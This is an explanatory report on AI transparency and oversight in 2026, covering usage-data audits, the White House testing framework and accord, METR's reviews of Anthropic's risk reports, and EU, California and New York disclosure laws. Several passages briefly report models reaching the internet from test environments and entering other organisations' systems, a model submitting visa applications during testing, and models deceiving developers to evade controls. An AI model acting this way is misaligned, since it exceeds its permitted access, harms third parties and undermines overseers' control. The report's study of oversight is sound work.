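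Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run. The samples excluded business accounts, and the Stanford study also excluded Claude Code and Cowork. The researchers could ask new questions, but because Anthropic drew the samples and ran the tool on its own servers, they couldn't confirm that the samples were random or that the labels matched the conversations.

An auditor working inside the company could draw a fresh random sample of conversations from the logs, label some of them by hand, and compare the result with the published figure. In most samples of 500 conversations, a subject that made up 10% of use would come out between about 7% and 13%, which is close enough to catch a serious error.

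Rare harms would need a different approach. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, so a random sample of 500 users would include, on average, fewer than one such person. The auditor would have to examine many conversations that the company's model had flagged, to see how many were false alarms, and even more that it had not flagged, to look for missed cases. The auditor would also need strict confidentiality rules, because people would be reading strangers' most private conversations.

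Specialists from Imperial College London audited Anthropic's pilot and checked whether its results exposed users. They did not check whether the results were accurate, and no outside auditor appears to have checked the accuracy of any company's published usage figures.

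## The White House framework and accord of 2026

In 2026 the US government arranged for outsiders to examine AI models, though companies' usage figures still go unaudited. In June, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to let officials test their most capable models before release. In September, six companies signed an accord agreeing to bring in external auditors. Neither arrangement is known to include a promise to publish the findings.

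### Early access for the government

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, mostly concerns cybersecurity. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help the government choose those partners. The partners get early access so they can use the model to better defend critical infrastructure.

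A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Under the order, the 30 days end when a developer releases a model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. People often describe them simply as the period before the model's release. If a company plans to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

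The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually good at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside the framework, although the White House put biological risks first on its list of dangers in 2023. The administration also left out open models, which anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That excludes some of the strongest Chinese models.

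Access to a model has one advantage over any transparency report, which is that officials can run their own tests instead of relying on the company's description. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar arrangements with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The order extended the offer to every developer with a qualifying model and assigned an intelligence agency to decide which models qualify.

The public gets no comparable access. The government's access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and the order has no provision for publishing test results or naming the models tested. A company could therefore show the government everything it knows about a model without telling its customers any of it. The order also contains no request for usage data. Its only provision about users directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

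### A framework the public can't read

CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration finished the framework around the start of August but did not release it. The public therefore didn't know the rules for the testing or the results.

On 1 September, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. It sought the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

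Eight days later, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. They included the Center for Democracy and Technology, where Nicholas had published his proposal on usage data, and groups as far apart politically as Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for national security, but wanted it to release the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules.

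The government quickly responded to the lawsuit by handing over 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus said revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request. By early November, the administration had declined to produce the key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

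The refusal came with an index of the 30 records, totaling 60 pages, that the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists some of them, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government claimed three exemptions for this document, which broadly protect classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and agencies' internal deliberations. The third mainly protects drafts and advice, so it is an odd fit for a finished policy. The framework does not appear to have become public since.

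Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them on purpose and escape the designation. But knowing how long a review takes, or what happens if officials object to a release, would probably not help a hacker.

### Whether the framework works as a licence

Trump's order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. The law and policy site Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

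*The Many Open Questions*, Conner's October article for Lawfare (2026), nevertheless calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system. The argument depends heavily on how the government treated two companies in June. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, a jailbreak report from Amazon apparently prompted the action. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that two weeks after the Commerce Department acted, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted.

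A company deciding in August whether to join a voluntary framework would have remembered both cases. It could legally decline, but it might then launch a model and lose it a few days later, which would be far worse than a 30-day wait. If companies believe that, the government doesn't need legal power to block a release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

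However, both cases came before the framework existed. They are good evidence that the government will use other powers to restrict a model, but weaker evidence of what happens to a company that stays out of the framework. The framework's text would be more informative, as would a case in which a developer declined to take part and released its model anyway.

Transformer called the June action against Anthropic the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release. The framework could be better for developers if the government tells them its objections before launch. For the public, it could still be worse than an ordinary licensing law. Under such a law, the criteria would normally be public and a company could challenge a refusal in court, but if an official only suggests that a company delay its model, there may be no refusal to challenge.

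Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models from American developers, so a restriction would take access away from one of the few government bodies outside the United States that examine these models closely.

### The September accord

Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, although the White House listed SpaceX in xAI's place by December. All except xAI had signed the White House commitments of 2023. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, did not sign the accord.

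The accord takes up a single page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
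2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The passage about hacking followed incidents disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission.

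Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

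A federal task force is following up on the accord, whereas nobody monitored the 2023 commitments. The companies met the task force on 3 December and agreed on the deadlines below, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column compares these deadlines with what an outsider could expect to see.

| Deadline | Commitment | What the public would see |
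|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Nothing, unless the company announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Nothing, unless the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Presumably the roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
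| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Nothing, unless the board reports on it |

### Who chooses the auditors and who reads their findings

The companies choose their own auditors, so an auditor that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Reuters quotes the White House as saying that the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Neither Reuters nor Mascellino mentions government approval of the choice, a list of qualified firms, or a test of independence.

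Listed companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so this arrangement need not make the audits worthless. But listed companies must publish the auditor's opinion, and a regulator inspects the audit firms. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the board, and the companies have not promised to show the auditors' findings to the public or the government. An auditor could conclude that a company's controls don't work, and the board could disagree, without anyone outside finding out.

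If a company hires its auditor on 31 December, the auditor will have only a month before the company's board committee should meet, and the minimum standards for the company's controls may not exist until the day of the meeting. The committee will probably have to rely mostly on the company's own staff the first time. After that, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

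The accord does not call for companies to report on user behaviour. Some of the monitoring would involve users indirectly, since a company has to examine some of their conversations to learn whether its model is helping people make chemical weapons. An auditor might then see how often people ask for such help and how often the model gives it. Companies have mostly left these misuse figures out of their public reports, and under the accord the figures would go to the board along with everything else. The number of children who use a chatbot and the number of users who show signs of a crisis are even further from the accord's subject.

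In October the task force separately told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and this led to the task force's first action, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Such reports could reach officials quickly, but the order does not commit the companies to informing the public.

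The chairman of the FTC helps lead the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). In principle, the FTC could treat a broken promise under the accord as a deceptive practice, as lawyers suggested for the 2023 commitments. This would be easy to show if a company never hired an auditor, but hiring a lenient one would satisfy the promise as written.

### What METR found in Anthropic's unpublished report

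A review of Anthropic's safety claims shows how much an outsider can add with access to unpublished material. The company published a redacted version of its August *Risk Report* (2026) and gave METR the internal version. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. An appendix described how the company monitors its models when its own staff use them.

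METR's reviewers agreed with that conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic keeps making its models more capable, so the reviewers' main reason in July could stop being true by the following spring. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

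Some of the examples in the internal report were missing from the public one. After reading them, METR rated Anthropic's monitoring lower than the public evidence alone would have suggested. Readers of the public version could see that Anthropic had removed material, but not whether it would have made the company look better or worse. Anthropic may have had a good reason to remove the examples, since details of what a monitoring system misses could help someone evade it, and METR was able to warn readers without publishing them.

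This was still a fairly light check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report, so they could judge its arguments but would have struggled to notice anything the company had left out. Anthropic also had the right to redact their review or block its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR states that it did not change any of its own conclusions in response to the company's comments.

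Anthropic has since given METR more freedom. On 15 October, it announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun. For its next review, on the danger of AI systems speeding up AI research, METR had a private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data from Anthropic. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

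Anthropic could redact non-public information from that second review, but METR had the right to tell readers whether the company had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. This is a practical compromise for audits that involve trade secrets or dangerous details. None of the safety frameworks that SaferAI reviewed in 2025 made as strong a commitment.

Anthropic chose METR, just as the accord's signatories will choose their auditors, and METR still criticised the company. The accord as reported does not stop the other signatories from asking their auditors to publish on similar terms, but it does not require them to, and a company that expects an unflattering review has the least reason to volunteer.

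### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, two months after the accord, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" of principles on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

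The G20 includes the United States, India, the European Union and China, whose developers have joined few of the voluntary commitments so far. A common rule on incidents could be useful to all of them. If an AI agent escaped from a test in one country and broke into computers in another, the second country would want to hear about it from the developer or the developer's government before affected organisations, such as hospitals, discovered it themselves.

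The proposal does not specify who would receive the disclosures. If companies had to inform only their home governments, the compact would resemble the American framework, and people in other countries would depend on a foreign government for warnings. Negotiators would also have to define an incident. A narrow definition might cover only models that escape human control or help with a serious attack. A broader one could include a chatbot that repeatedly gives dangerous medical advice, which companies could report only if they examined what happens to their users. Even under the broader definition, the public would get a record of known failures but not the figures on ordinary use needed to judge how common they are.

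American support is uncertain. Michael Kratsios rejected centralised global oversight at the New Delhi summit, but he also attended the task force's December meeting. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee requested in September.

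## Disclosure required by law in Europe and the United States

The European Union and California already require developers of powerful AI models to disclose information about them, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The EU requires more information than either state, but most of it goes to a regulator rather than the public. California requires developers to publish more than the EU does, but about a narrower set of dangers. None of the three AI laws requires developers to publish how many people use their models or for what purposes.

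### What the EU AI Act demands, and who sees it

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones, according to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

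The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. Developers of free and open-source models below that level are exempt from most of the documentation duties.

A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), although the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still satisfy the Act in some other way. Meta is one such company, having refused to sign, according to the ODI, a British non-profit that works on data.

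Under the Act and the Code together, a developer produces these documents:

| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on design, training and intended uses | AI Office, and national authorities through it | On request |
| Documentation for companies that build products on the model | Those companies | When the model goes on the market |
| Summary of the training data | The public | When the model goes on the market |
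| Report on systemic risks and safeguards (riskiest models only) | AI Office | By release, with later updates |
| Shortened version of that report | The public | Only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Reports of serious incidents (riskiest models only) | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Within 2 to 15 days |

The training-data summary is the only one of these that every developer must publish. Signatories are only "encouraged to consider" publishing the technical documentation. When the AI Office requests any of that documentation, it must state its legal basis and purpose, ask only for what it strictly needs, and keep trade secrets confidential. The ODI wanted publication to be mandatory, and warned that the open text boxes on the Code's form let companies give sparse answers. Some organisations, including Hugging Face, published reports in the EU's format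 anyway.

The form's "Use" section asks for a link to the developer's acceptable use policy and about 200 words on either the intended uses or the uses the developer restricts or prohibits. As under the White House commitments, the developer doesn't have to report any actual use.

### Monitoring and incidents under the European code

The Code's chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk, comes closer to covering how people actually use models. In its report to the AI Office, a signatory must describe "how the model has been used and is expected to be used". The first version can't contain much about public use, because hardly anyone outside the company has used the model before release, but updates could contain more. The European Commission expects an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions, and another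 if changes in a model's use seriously undermine the case that its risks are acceptable.

The Code doesn't set a format for describing use. One company could send a table of tasks by country, and another could send a one-paragraph statement that customers use the model for writing and programming. But the AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, so its staff can at least ask for more detail.

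Signatories must also monitor their models after release. The Code lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, records of users breaking the rules, and privacy-protecting logs of inputs and outputs. Companies must consider the list but need not use every method. The monitoring is meant to reveal systemic risks, so a developer would look for people seeking help with a chemical weapon but could ignore questions about medication.

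As part of this monitoring, signatories give independent evaluators free access to their models. A company normally can't delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days. The signatories of September's White House accord made no comparable promise about their auditors.

The deadlines for an initial incident report depend on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
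- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or for a violation of fundamental rights

The reporting period begins when the company learns of its model's involvement, and the company must include any related patterns from its monitoring, such as totals of near misses. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm, even indirectly, is enough to require a report, so a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could be reportable. This makes the provision the strongest on harm to users in any of the three AI laws. But a company that rarely examines conversations will have fewer suspicions to report, and the Code has no provision for telling the public.

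### How a count of users disappeared from the Code

Two of the AI Act's criteria for deciding whether a model presents systemic risk concern its reach. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and it also considers the number of registered end-users. A model trained with modest computing power could therefore come under the stricter rules for models with systemic risk because it is widely used.

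The European Commission published its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 19 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The draft called for developers of the riskiest models to keep a record of each model's reach, "in particular the number of registered business users established in the Union". Developers would have given this figure to regulators on request, but the draft did not call for them to publish it.

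Industry objected in the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which is marked confidential and names no author. It became public because Germany makes lobbyists file the papers they send to the government. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) shows that Google's German subsidiary sent the paper to the federal ministry for digital affairs and transport on 25 February 2025 and later filed it. The paper was written on behalf of several "companies endorsing this letter", so Google may not have written it alone.

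According to the paper, the requirement "conflates user volume with model-specific risk". This is partly right, since a model with a hundred users could help one of them make a weapon, while a model with a hundred million could be used mostly for low-risk tasks such as correcting spelling. But the draft asked for the number of users alongside test results and risk assessments. The paper also argued that using reach as a measure of risk could disadvantage smaller providers of high-risk models, but it is hard to see how, because a small provider would have few users to report.

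The companies had a better legal argument, which was that several of the draft's documentation requirements, including this one, went beyond the Act. The Act requires the Commission to consider user numbers, but the annexes that list what developers must document don't mention them.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) report in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that the Code's third draft mentioned user numbers only in an appendix, as one of many features that might make a model risky. The final Code's list of additional documents for the AI Office covers the model's architecture, integration into products, evaluations and safeguards, but not the number of users.

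Google's paper may not have caused the change, since many others commented on the draft and the lobby register doesn't record what the ministry did with the paper. The companies also wanted to stop outside assessors from disclosing results publicly, but the final Code protects evaluators who publish. The companies got more of what they wanted on publication by developers. The drafters had already softened the second draft in response to providers' complaints, but it still committed companies to publish their risk reports or something similar, with redactions. The final Code requires only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

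The Act still includes criteria on reach, so the Commission still needs figures to apply them. Röttger and colleagues, writing for the Commission's research centre, concluded that these figures have to come from the companies that make models available, and proposed that large companies report each model's monthly users to the regulator. They rejected the alternatives because downloads and social media mentions measure fame more than use, and survey respondents know that they use ChatGPT but not which model is behind it.

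Suppose a developer's chatbot has 5 million registered European users in a month, plus visitors from 300,000 internet addresses who didn't log in. The developer also sells API access to 2,000 customers, one of which runs a tutoring app with a million pupils. The developer's own records would show the tutoring company as a single user. Under the proposal, that company would report its million pupils itself, and the regulator would add the figures to get a total of about 6.3 million. Some people would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

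The researchers wanted the count because some harms depend on how many people use a system. A slight political bias in a chatbot's answers hardly matters if a thousand people use it, but it could shift public opinion if a hundred million do. They consider such harms less severe than a catastrophe but "almost certainly materialising right now". Their proposal would give a regulator the number of people exposed to a bias but no information about those people's conversations. They left open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

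### Thin compliance with the training-data duty

The duty to publish a summary of training data is the best early test of whether developers obey the AI Act, because anyone can check whether a summary exists. In March 2026, seven months after the duty took effect, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about their data, far less than the Commission's template requires. OpenAI, Google and xAI had all released new models since the duty began, so the extra time allowed for older models doesn't excuse them.

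The researchers graded the five summaries they could find, and all passed except Microsoft's, for its Phi model. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open-source model, got top marks in every category. Small teams had managed what much richer companies had not, so the workload is unlikely to be the reason. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness and employs Gahntz, supported the research, but others can easily confirm that a public document is missing.

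Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the companies were taking advantage of the Commission's inability to issue fines at the time. If so, the companies treated a legal duty without a penalty much as several signatories had treated their promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers over new models since August 2026. Whether the large developers now publish proper summaries will be better evidence of what the law can achieve than their conduct in the first year.

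### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It replaced a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

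California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm ZwillGen. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so some models fall under the strict European rules but not California's. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a start-up with a very powerful model but few sales would have lighter duties.

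Large developers must publish a safety framework, like the ones companies first promised in Seoul, and update it every year. Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders were involved.

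Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Under the White House commitments, by contrast, readers couldn't tell whether a company had left anything out.

SB 53 defines incidents much more narrowly than the European code. A developer reports a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of incident:

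- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic" means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident reports are confidential, but from 2027 the state will publish an anonymised annual summary.

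California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their own frameworks. California therefore doesn't have to show that a broken safety promise influenced any consumer, which settles, for catastrophic risk, the question lawyers have debated about the White House commitments since 2023.

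But nobody routinely checks the disclosures. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI, such as accountability and care for data, and found only partial or vague agreement.

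Whistleblowers may be a more effective check than they seem. In SB 53, the California Legislature strengthened protections for employees who report violations, and an employee can know that a company skipped a test it described in public. Employees are less likely to know what millions of users experienced. On that subject, SB 53 requires companies to disclose only intended uses and restrictions, not figures on users, refusals, closed accounts or signs of distress.

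### New York's RAISE Act and the threat of a federal override

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. Amendments agreed with the legislature brought it close to California's law. The two laws have the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, impose similar duties to publish, and define an incident in much the same way. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

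New York's law is stricter than California's in three ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The state is also setting up an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers. Like California, New York doesn't require developers to disclose usage data.

Congress could override both laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft legislation that would override them. The order cannot itself overturn state laws, so a court or Congress would have to do so. Members of Congress were still working on federal AI rules in September 2026. Trump's framework for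 giving officials early access to models does not replace the state laws, since it does not require developers to publish anything.

When he signed SB 53, Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If Congress copied the law nationwide and let states go further, people in the 48 states other than California and New York would gain. But if Congress also barred stricter state laws, New York would lose its 72-hour deadline, and no state could add a duty to report how people use AI. For that reason, a group that considers SB 53 a good first step opposes it as a federal standard.

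### Researchers' right to data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives outside researchers a legal right to the kind of data that AI companies otherwise share only by choice. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must show independence from commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, protect the data and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The company can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator decides whether to make them.

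The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which this law defines to include harm to elections, children and people's mental well-being. AI developers' usage reports mostly omit these subjects. By comparison, Anthropic itself chose the three groups that received access in its pilot.

Article 40 covers only platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, far above the 45 million needed for designation. But ChatGPT only partly fits the law's definitions of these services. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores what users provide and spreads it to the public, while a chatbot answers one person in private. It defines a search engine as a service that takes queries and searches, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT does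 this when it looks something up, but not when it gives someone emotional support. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT.

Article 40 therefore covers some chatbots and probably not others. Google Search is a designated service, so researchers have a good case for requesting data about the AI answers inside it. They have a much weaker case for a separate app that never searches the web. If the Commission designated only ChatGPT's search feature, researchers might get conversations in which people used it to look up a medicine, but not those in which they asked the model directly. Drawing on Article 40, the ODI suggests having independent researchers assess an AI model's likely effects before release and publish their findings. That would help with foreseeable risks, but legislators would have to extend the right of access to let researchers study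 actual conversations.

### One death and one user count under each set of rules

Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers and shuts down the patient monitors, and one patient dies. The company that made the model finds the criminal's account a week later. Suppose also that a health ministry wants to know how many people use the same model.

| Commitment or law | Must the company report the death? | Must it disclose the number of users? |
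|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No, though it promised to work toward sharing information about risks | No |
| New Delhi commitments, 2026 | No | Possibly, as part of its published findings on adoption |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, to the AI Office, within two to ten days of learning of the model's role | Not routinely, though the AI Office can request information it needs |
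| California's SB 53 | Probably not | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | No |
| Digital Services Act | No | Yes, twice a year, if the service counts as an online platform or search engine |

The European deadline for reporting the attack depends on how the company classifies it. It would have two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five if it was a serious breach, and ten if only the death counted. California wouldn't require a report. One death is far below the state's catastrophic threshold, though 60 deaths would have required one. Nobody stole the model, and the developer didn't lose control of it, since the agent did what the criminal wanted.

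The only firm duty to publish how many users a service has comes from a law written for social media and search. OpenAI publishes a figure for ChatGPT search because of that law. The figure covers the service rather than a particular model and is not broken down by age or purpose, so the health ministry could learn little from it about who asks for medical advice.

### The case for law and the case for voluntary promises

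Laws can cover companies that decline to make voluntary commitments. xAI and Mistral never joined the White House commitments, and Meta refused to sign the European code, but all three must follow the AI Act if they offer their models in the EU. Voluntary commitments tend to miss the companies outsiders would most like to hear from, because a company with something to hide can decline to sign.

Penalties are a less reliable advantage. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of that revenue, and paying it might cost less than publishing an embarrassing test result. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $600 million. California's fine could still matter, because a finding that a company broke the law would hurt its reputation more than a think tank's complaint that it broke a promise.

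The rules on false statements may matter more than the fines. Nobody checks what companies tell the OECD, but the European Commission can fine a company that answers its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company's lawyers will therefore read a document for the AI Office more carefully than a voluntary questionnaire. This could also make the document vaguer, since the company may have to defend any precise statement it makes.

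A narrow disclosure law can evidently pass quickly, at least after a more ambitious one has failed. According to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), legislators introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 and it became law on 29 September, less than nine months later. The New Delhi signatories gave themselves longer than that to publish their first findings. The AI Act, however, supports the expectation that voluntary promises are faster than laws, because more than five years passed between the Commission's proposal in April 2021 and its first power to fine the developer of a general-purpose model.

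Voluntary commitments cross borders more easily than laws do. Indian, Canadian and American companies made the same commitment in New Delhi, and a ministry in Kenya will be able to read whatever they publish. The ministry has no right to see the reports that the same companies send to Brussels or Sacramento. But it could also read documents that companies published because a law required it, so this is partly an argument for laws that require publication.

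A law can require companies to disclose usage data while leaving the method open, as the European code does for monitoring. It could require each company to report the share of its users who seek medical advice, along with the definition and sample behind the figure, and let regulators standardise the method later. This would address the strongest argument for voluntary disclosure, which is that nobody yet knows the best way to measure usage. A law passed in 2025 that specified a method might have committed companies to the seven-day samples that Anthropic gave up in 2026, and a legislature would have had little basis for choosing between counting messages and counting conversations.

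Voluntary commitments have also preceded legal requirements. California made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers less than two years after companies first promised them in Seoul. The second draft of the European code reused the Seoul text's wording on when companies may withhold commercial secrets. Legislators find it easier to require something that companies have already shown they can do. That may partly explain why the AI laws require so little information about users, since both the European code and SB 53 were finished before any company had promised to give a government figures on use.
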